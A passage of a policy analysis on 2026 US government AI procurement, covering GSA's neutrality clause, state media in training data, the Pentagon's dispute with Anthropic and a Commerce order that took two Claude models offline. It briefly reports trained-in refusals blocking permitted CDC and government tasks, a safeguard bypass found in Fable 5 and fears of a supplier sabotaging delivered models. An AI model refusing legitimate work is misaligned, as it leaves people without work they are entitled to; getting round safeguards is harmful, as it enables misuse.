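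GSA published a softer draft on 17 June. It dropped the sweeping licence and gave contractors written notice and time to fix a problem before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft drew more than 75 comments, many of them hostile. The software company Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform accountable for other companies' models and asked GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). Nvidia objected that the clause would shut out open-weight models, because their publishers may never see government data or sign a government contract. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' association, wrote that contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality".

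At the end of September, GSA issued the clause as a "deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The table compares the March draft with the terms reported in Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*.

| Subject | March draft | Clause in force since 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to make the system truthful and objective | "Reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model for accuracy and objectivity |
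| Neutrality | No favouring of "ideological dogmas" such as DEI, and no intentional partisan judgments | Ban on partisan judgments removed; contractors must still supply documents on the principles if asked |
| Government tests | Bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" | The same |
| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped at 25% of the order |

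The cap reduces the pressure on providers by limiting what a dispute over bias can cost them. But the words "design, train and configure" increase it, because they cover how the model is made as well as its settings.

Contractors must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that makes the model more biased or less truthful. A school using the same model has no right to this notice unless it negotiates one. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause, which also gives the customer access to a successor model and a chance to test it. A large company might negotiate such a clause at its next renewal, but a single school has little bargaining power.

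GSA planned to add the clause to its catalogue contracts on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about the one-dollar deals, greeted the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles" with "Hallelujah". In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, she calls the requirement technically and contractually unworkable. But GSA cannot repeal a presidential order, and on 20 October the Pentagon sent its buyers contract templates that enforce both principles and told them that compliance was mandatory, Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*. A provider that sells to the Pentagon and through GSA's catalogue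 may therefore agree to two different standards for the same model.

### Fair purchasing or pressure on speech

The government has good reason to want politically neutral AI. Officials serve citizens of every party, and in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, slanted chatbots swayed both Democrats and Republicans. A benefits office that wants its summaries free of politics is asking for what it would expect of a human clerk. Private customers remain free to buy whatever they like, and the order says the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. At the signing, however, Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

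Critics object mainly that nobody can tell what the standard forbids. Brookings asked what freedom from "ideological dogmas such as DEI" means in practice. The order counts the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI. If an economist at the Labor Department asked a model whether employers discriminate, an accurate answer would describe experiments in which researchers sent out matching CVs under different names. Truth-seeking seems to require that answer, but an unfriendly official could call it ideological.

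GSA's milder wording reduces this problem but does not remove it. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, told Will that she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and feared that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for "political weaponization", but that an official could still try to coerce a company. A nervous provider might also change more than anyone had asked, because it cannot know exactly what the clause allows.

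Whether the rule affects private speech depends on how the provider responds. In a 2013 case about AIDS funding, *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, the US Supreme Court held that the government may decide what its own money pays for, but may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. By that reasoning, a condition on a government edition seems lawful, while an order to retrain the public model as well would be open to challenge. The reasoning is harder to apply if a provider changes the public model voluntarily because one model is cheaper than two. Pupils and newspaper readers would still get the altered answers, but there would be no government order for a court to strike down.

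### China's rules for public chatbots

China regulates the public product directly. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model, by further training if necessary, and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could sway public opinion also need a security assessment. A 2024 technical standard set out how to test for compliance, requiring a bank of at least 2,000 questions and a pass rate of 90%.

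The American and Chinese rules have almost opposite scopes. The American rule covers models that officials use and places no legal limits on the public product. The Chinese measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt tools that companies, universities and other bodies use only internally. An American provider can therefore give up federal business and keep selling to everyone else, but a Chinese provider that rejects the content rules loses the right to serve the public, so it has little reason to build a freer model for a small group of customers.

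A model's political slant can also reach users abroad when its weights are used in other countries. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, used a language model to compare nine current models' answers to questions about China. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave the most favourable answers in both English and Chinese. The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from regulation and how much from the text DeepSeek trained on.

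### State media in training data

Governments can influence AI models by publishing a lot of free text, even if they neither buy nor regulate those models. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this influence in China in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for long passages that matched about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that teaches official doctrine. Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a provider that excluded those sites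 would still have taken in most of the matching documents.

Commercial providers don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the models had memorized. They gave several models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, and the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them. That was at least as high as the rate for common phrases from the Chinese web.

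Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They trained some versions on scripted news, some on unscripted state-controlled news about the same topics and dates, and others on ordinary Chinese web text. All three made the model's answers in Chinese more favourable to China's government, but scripted news had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. The original model agreed that China is an autocracy, but the version trained on scripted news denied it and cited the "people's democracy".

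The team also compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their language. Commercial models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. When Messing, a member of the team, repeated the test on current models with 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Other differences between the countries could explain this correlation, as the researchers acknowledge. The Llama experiment is better evidence of cause, but it used an old, small model that had seen little Chinese.

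Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media made up 0.19% of pages in an English web collection in 2025, but 7.8% of those in Belarusian and 17.8% in Uyghur. Within the English state media, the share from outlets whose editorial line a government controls rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The most recent jump came mainly because editorially independent outlets had blocked the crawlers that collect training text. These shares depend partly on classification, because Li and colleagues applied 2025 labels to every year, and those labels count Voice of America as controlled. With 2022 labels, the share still rose from 33% to 82%.

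A government edition that searches the web could pick up political slant from its sources, however carefully the provider had trained it. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media before answering questions about territorial disputes, the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language outlets aimed at foreigners had the strongest effect.

The American neutrality principle would not cover most of this, because it forbids only judgments that developers encode intentionally. If xAI's explanation was right, the principle would not have covered Grok's searches for Musk's opinions either. The truth-seeking principle applies whether or not developers intended the result, and Vought allows agencies to ask for test results in several languages. An agency that tests a model only in English could easily overlook a slant that appears mainly in Uyghur or Belarusian.

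## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026 concerned Anthropic's military contract, whereas the neutrality rule applies to every company that sells language models to the US government. But within a week, officials who deal with housing finance, public health and veterans' services had lost access to Claude because of the dispute. For four weeks it also threatened companies that used Claude for work unconnected with the government.

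### The two exclusions

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, under a usage policy looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 the permitted uses included offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The policy never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks a target and attacks it without a human decision.

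These limits caused no trouble at first. The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August 2026 in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, a case in the Northern District of California. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Lin found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then a contract worth up to $200 million.

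In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons by itself, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still go further than legislators had considered.

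In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause. xAI accepted such terms the next month. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept them too. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar it from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel a company to supply what it needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

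### The measures of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it had six months to phase it out. The order also covered agencies unrelated to defence. Lin's first ruling in the case, quoted in *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, gave the example of the National Endowment for the Arts using Claude to design its website.

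A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted two orders of his own on X. He directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with Anthropic. As written, the second order covered dealings unrelated to the military, so a university that did research for the navy could not have bought Claude for its students.

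On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation under two laws. Section 3252 lets him exclude suppliers from the Pentagon's national security systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets an agency head exclude a supplier from that agency's information technology, including work done by subcontractors. Michael Endrias and Alan Z. Rozenshtein (2026), writing on the legal website Lawfare, found only one publicly reported earlier use of either power. The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's post because it did not restrict contractors' other business, but he did not withdraw the post.

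### Civilian agencies that dropped Claude

Agencies began to comply the same day. The table shows the first steps that Lin's ruling records at 13 civilian departments and agencies.

| Agency | First steps |
|---|---|
| Treasury | Ended all use; Claude was gone from its systems within the week |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced an end to all use |
| State Department | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and drop it as a subcontractor |
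| General Services Administration | Suspended Claude on USAi, its shared AI platform for agencies |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude, then announced a general ban |
| Homeland Security | Ordered firewall blocks for all staff |
| Energy | Its nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders and paused projects that used Claude |
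| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable Claude |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to remove Claude from a website and make it inaccessible |
| NASA | Ended at least some access |
| Commerce | Several offices removed Anthropic's products |

These notices mostly name the tool but not the work it was used for. The nuclear security agency paused funded projects, and one of Anthropic's business partners switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But nobody has shown publicly how many benefits letters, inspections or research tasks the ban delayed, so the harm to the public is hard to judge. Health and Human Services told staff to look for dependencies and alternatives only after it had announced the shutdown, which suggests it did not know what would stop working.

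On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that suspended the measures before her while the case continued. It restored the position before 27 February, which allowed agencies to use Claude again but didn't require them to. By April, according to news reports, NASA and the National Security Agency were deploying Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. GSA also sells Anthropic's models again. But the partner that worked for the Food and Drug Administration had already moved to another model, and a team that has rebuilt its software around a rival has little reason to switch back.

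### Fear among private customers

More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, many of them worried about what might happen to companies associated with it. Law firms warned clients that it might be safest to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and frozen partnerships. Anthropic estimated that, if the measures stayed in place, it would lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, as well as several billion dollars of its total revenue, in 2026.

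The evidence of fear is stronger than the evidence of lost private business. The one switch that Lin described in detail involved a government contract, so it doesn't show a company dropping Claude from purely private work. The injunction also came after only four weeks, before most companies could have replaced a model they relied on. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave them little weight because the injunction had removed most of the threat by then.

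The dispute concerned the military's use of Claude Gov, a separate government edition, but Trump and Hegseth directed their orders at Anthropic and everything it sold. The separate edition therefore did not protect the bankers and researchers who used commercial versions of Claude.

### What Anthropic could do after delivery

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, led the negotiations and wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation.

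Lin found that once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, the company can't see what users type, change the model or switch it off. The model stays the same until the Pentagon installs a new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers test first. A monitoring tool in Claude Gov scores how risky each prompt looks, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the tool can't block anything. The two exclusions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

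The government offered no evidence against this and changed its argument, now saying that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. At a hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* on 30 July, covered by Parloff (2026), the government's lawyers warned of guardrails that the company might not disclose. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

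A supplier can still influence a model after delivery through its training. Anthropic trains some refusals into Claude's weights, so they remain wherever the model is deployed. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit stressed that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks that government users requested. In one case, in 2025, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic then worked with the agency and outside partners to make the model usable for public health work. The episode shows that limits designed for the general public can obstruct a specialist public body even when no sabotage is involved.

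Most other customers depend on their supplier more than the Pentagon did. A school usually uses Claude on servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, so its access can end immediately. This happened in June 2026, when an export order took two Claude models offline.

### Lin's ruling against the wider measures

In August Lin decided the case almost entirely in Anthropic's favour. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had acted without giving it a fair chance to respond. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin read it as aimed at covert attacks such as malicious code rather than a company's open refusal of a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped steps the law requires, including a reasoned finding that no milder measure would work.

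She thought the official reasons were a pretext. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". It is hard to believe the Pentagon was close to signing a contract with a company it really expected to sabotage its weapons systems.

Lin called Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic a "secondary boycott", a term from labour disputes for pressuring a company by targeting the businesses that deal with it. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban and argued that the court should not take Hegseth's post literally. Lin refused, because Hegseth had announced the ban as final and effective immediately, and the Pentagon could enforce it quietly by giving contracts to other companies.

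American courts give the government more leeway to react to speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it regulates the public. Lin decided that this leeway did not apply, because ordering private companies to boycott Anthropic goes well beyond ending a contract. She added that the measures would have failed the more lenient test too.

Lin's ruling doesn't require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The department can let a contract lapse or choose a supplier that accepts its terms, as long as it acts lawfully. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) criticized the ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that Lin had underrated the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

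### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. That phrase fits the designation better than the measures before Lin, which also affected other companies and agencies.

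On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act's definition is broader than section 3252's, covering the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample grounds to see such a risk in Claude, citing the trained-in restrictions and a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas military operation. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that over-restricted models might shut down and make operations fail.

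On the overseas operation, Lin found only that an Anthropic executive had apparently questioned a use of Claude in a conversation with a defence software company. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

The two courts also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sets out the majority's reasoning, which relies on the order of events. The Pentagon kept giving Anthropic work although the company had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic rejected the contract term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal had caused the designation. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same events, because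 the exclusions had been in place for two years and Hegseth threatened a designation only after the disagreement became public.

Timing alone can't show whether the government acted because Anthropic refused the term or because it criticised the government in public, since Amodei's statement of 26 February did both. Lin had stronger evidence in Michael's memo, which said the risk had increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. But a long quarrel in the press could also make a customer doubt a supplier it had no wish to silence.

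The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, concluded that the 2018 act did not authorise the designation, so she did not decide the free-speech question. Some outside critics agree with her about the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took key meanings from a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

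### What remains in force

Together the rulings removed the measures that affected civilian agencies and private business, and left a military exclusion in place.

| Measure | Whom it covered | After the rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on dealings with Anthropic | Every company that does business with the military | Struck down |
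| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Struck down |
| Designation under the 2018 act | The Pentagon's information systems and contractors' work for it | Upheld |

According to the law firm commentary by Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), the final relief left the Pentagon free to pick another supplier, and the designation under the 2018 act was not part of the case before Lin. This is why Michael could still call Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early September, as the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says* reports. A contractor may not use Claude in its work for the Pentagon but may use it for a bank or a civilian agency, a division that SiliconANGLE (2026) had already described after the April decision.

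The government appealed against Lin's March injunction, and both parties agreed to pause that appeal until the Washington court ruled. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The case had not been settled by mid-November, when the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing.

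### Buying power or a private veto

On one view of the dispute, the state used its power as a customer to pressure a company's other customers. Hegseth's ban fits this view closely. The Pentagon could have ended its own contract, and Anthropic had offered to help with the transition, but Hegseth tried to make thousands of companies choose between working with the military and using Claude. Trump's order is a milder case, because a government may decide which software its own staff use. But nobody claimed that Claude was failing the Treasury or the housing regulator, which dropped it because of a dispute they had no part in.

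The designation under the 2018 act is harder to describe this way, because it covers the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, and a military customer's concerns should not extend much beyond these. Lin's ruling and the D.C. Circuit's therefore contradict each other less than they first appear to, although the two courts disagree sharply about why the government acted.

Hegseth described the dispute as a private company seeking "veto power" over military decisions. The best evidence for this came from Michael, who said Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its exclusions. Lin understood this as an offer of flexibility. On either reading, the company would have decided during a military operation whether an excluded use could go ahead, and voters can't remove Anthropic's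 executives.

A supplier's veto is powerful only if the customer has no alternative. When Apple and Google set the terms for contact tracing, Latvia had no third maker of phone software to turn to. By contrast, Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Anthropic had also disclosed its exclusions in advance and had no way to enforce them once the model was delivered, so its power lay mainly in being able to decline a sale.

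That protection would disappear if every leading provider kept the same exclusions, since the companies would then jointly decide which lawful things a government could do with the best AI. Having several suppliers also has a drawback. The Pentagon could more easily punish Anthropic because it could replace Claude, and other providers watched it happen. A school district or a small country lacks both of the Pentagon's advantages, since it is too small to frighten a provider and may find that no other provider offers what it needs.

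Neither court decided whether an AI system should be allowed to monitor Americans on a large scale or choose its own targets. Lin left the Pentagon free to insist on "all lawful uses", and the D.C. Circuit held that balancing the risks of the technology was the defense secretary's job. A statute restricting AI surveillance would bind the Pentagon whichever model it used. Without such a law, the limits depend partly on the supplier, because the Pentagon can remove both exclusions by replacing Claude with a model sold for any lawful purpose.

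## The June 2026 order that took two Claude models offline

The Pentagon's measures required agencies and contractors to stop using Claude, but Anthropic could still supply everyone else. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny certain users access to its two newest models. Within five hours nobody could use them, including the American banks, universities and software firms that the order did not cover.

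### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and agencies access to Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity models so they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

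The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed Commerce had sent the letter. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all its customers.

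Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The script received its last reply shortly before 9:59 p.m., then an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model. According to 9to5Mac, new conversations in Anthropic's own apps moved to Opus 4.8 or another model the customer had chosen, while open Fable conversations ended with an error. Companies that had built Fable into their own software had to switch it to another model themselves.

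| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Open to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Commerce approves access for listed US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Available worldwide, with cloud companies' platforms to follow | Available to the listed US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

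### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not itself require a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all users, an outcome Hickok calls a "global kill switch".

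Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough because of the "deemed export" rule. US export law controls knowledge as well as goods, and it treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. If an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled design to a French colleague, the law treats that as an export to France. Under this rule, a Canadian nurse's use of Fable in a Chicago hospital could count as an export.

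Anthropic would have had little chance of spotting the nurse. A provider usually knows who pays for an account and roughly where a connection comes from. The hospital may know its employees' citizenship, but it has no reason to send it to a software supplier. If the hospital uses another company's product built on Claude, Anthropic may not even know the nurse exists. Universities would face the same problem with their foreign students. The law firm Steptoe noted that, in the extreme case, global firms might have to use citizenship rather than role to decide which lawyers could use which tools.

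Some commentators doubt that the order forced Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. britishprogress, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, writes that the company "opted" to withdraw the model from Americans too, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, remarks that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown did make the order's effects visible to American customers. But Anthropic had only a few hours on a Friday evening, and asking users to declare their nationality would have put it at risk of violating the order whenever someone lied. Anthropic also did not use a nationality check to restore either model in the weeks that followed.

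Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which Reddie quotes, restored access to Mythos for organisations named as "trusted partners". It let them use the model without a licence, and the permission also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could enforce a rule like this because it knows which organisations hold its accounts.

A provider can easily separate customers by organisation, product or contract, but it may be unable to tell apart the people using one account. Having separate Fable and Mythos products did not keep either online on 12 June, because the order covered both products, which were built on the same model. The separation helped only when access was being restored, because officials could approve the restricted product for some organisations before releasing the public one.

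### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government did not publish the order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the danger. As Reddie reconstructs it, an Amazon researcher had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reported it to officials, who feared that criminals or hostile states could use the method for cyberattacks.

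That fear was reasonable. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable is the same model with stronger safeguards. Anyone who removed all of them would have something close to Mythos, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell to the public.

Anthropic replied that the Amazon finding fell far short of this. In its tests, older and weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, produced the same results, so an attacker would have gained nothing by using Fable. It argued that no company can yet make a model impossible to trick, and that applying a standard of recalling products over one narrow flaw across the industry would stop almost every new release. Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe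 releases, but wants a law to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

Anthropic's technical case is more detailed than the government's, but the company was defending its own product and ran the comparison itself. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the company improved them. The government kept its reasons private, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials had evidence that Anthropic never saw.

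Accounts of the order's legal basis are also partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likeliest source. Under that act, Commerce can privately tell a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but an order against every foreigner was unprecedented. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) adds that the government was now stretching laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. A user in Paris who asks Fable a question receives text, while the model's weights stay on the provider's servers.

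Just Security also reports speculation that the government singled out Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 later that month weakens this suspicion. OpenAI at first gave the models only to a small group of trusted partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Still, OpenAI was holding back a new release, whereas Anthropic had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

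### What the settlement changed for other users

Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, computing power for government research, and prompt warnings about serious attempts at misuse. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

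The settlement also changed Fable for people who had nothing to do with national security. Anthropic trained a new filter, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies, and says it blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, Fable tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. A programmer at a bank or a student fixing a class project may get a weaker model's answer because of a concern about hackers. The government could cause this without buying Fable or setting any rule for banks and universities.

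Security had already affected how Anthropic handled customers' data. To detect misuse, the company had made it mandatory to keep data from Fable for 30 days, and it admitted that this policy had real drawbacks with customers. A law firm or clinic with strict confidentiality rules might reasonably object to the policy, even if it would never ask the model about computer security.

### Businesses, public bodies and researchers

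The best-documented business complaint came from Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation technology and uses Anthropic's models. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. The company asked the judge to cancel the order and claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). This is the plaintiff's description, and few companies can have come to depend on Fable in three days. But a small firm could have planned a new product around the model and lost sales or investors when it disappeared. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued.

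The European Union had one of the clearest losses among public bodies. Anthropic offered it access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and Chatham House says the EU lost that access days later. The order also covered people defending computer networks in allied countries. If Mythos is as good at finding weaknesses as Anthropic says, the order denied a useful tool to many of the people who have to repair those weaknesses, as well as to attackers.

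The evidence on science is mostly warnings. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026) covers a parliamentary committee's concern that foreign governments could cut British researchers off from AI, quantum computing and space technology. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* reports that researchers gave a similar warning about frontier AI in general, citing the June order as an example of how quickly access can change. Neither warning is evidence that any experiment stopped or any class was not taught in June.

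The damage was limited because the two models had been on the market for only three days, and hardly any institution had built its daily work around them. Anthropic's other models also kept running, so most customers could go back to the one they had used the week before. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but for most of them this meant only that they could try it.

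The shutdown is stronger evidence of how a failure spreads. Customers in every domain lost the two models on the same evening, whatever their contract or edition. They could fall back on another Claude model only because the order named just two. If a future order covered every model from one provider, a hospital would need an account with a second provider and software that could use it. It would also have far less time to prepare than the six months the Pentagon got to phase out Claude.

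### Who got access back first

Between 26 and 30 June, an organisation's access to Mythos depended on whether it was on Lutnick's list. Chatham House notes that all the companies and agencies on the list were American. If two banks competed for the same customers and only one was on such a list, that bank could search its systems for weaknesses with the best tool available, while its rival would have to use an older one. In Walzer's terms, holding political office would have conferred an advantage in the market.

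Someone had always chosen who could use Mythos. Before the order, Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners itself, and a company it left out had no right of appeal either. There is a decent argument that the government should make this choice, because officials answer to voters, at least indirectly, and may know more than a company does about threats to power stations or payment systems.

But the government made the decision by private letter. Lutnick wrote only that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place, so a rejected hospital or newspaper could not learn from the letter what it would have to change. A newspaper that had criticised the administration could not know whether that had counted against it. There is no evidence that Lutnick chose partners for political reasons, but a published standard and a right of appeal would make such a choice easier to detect.

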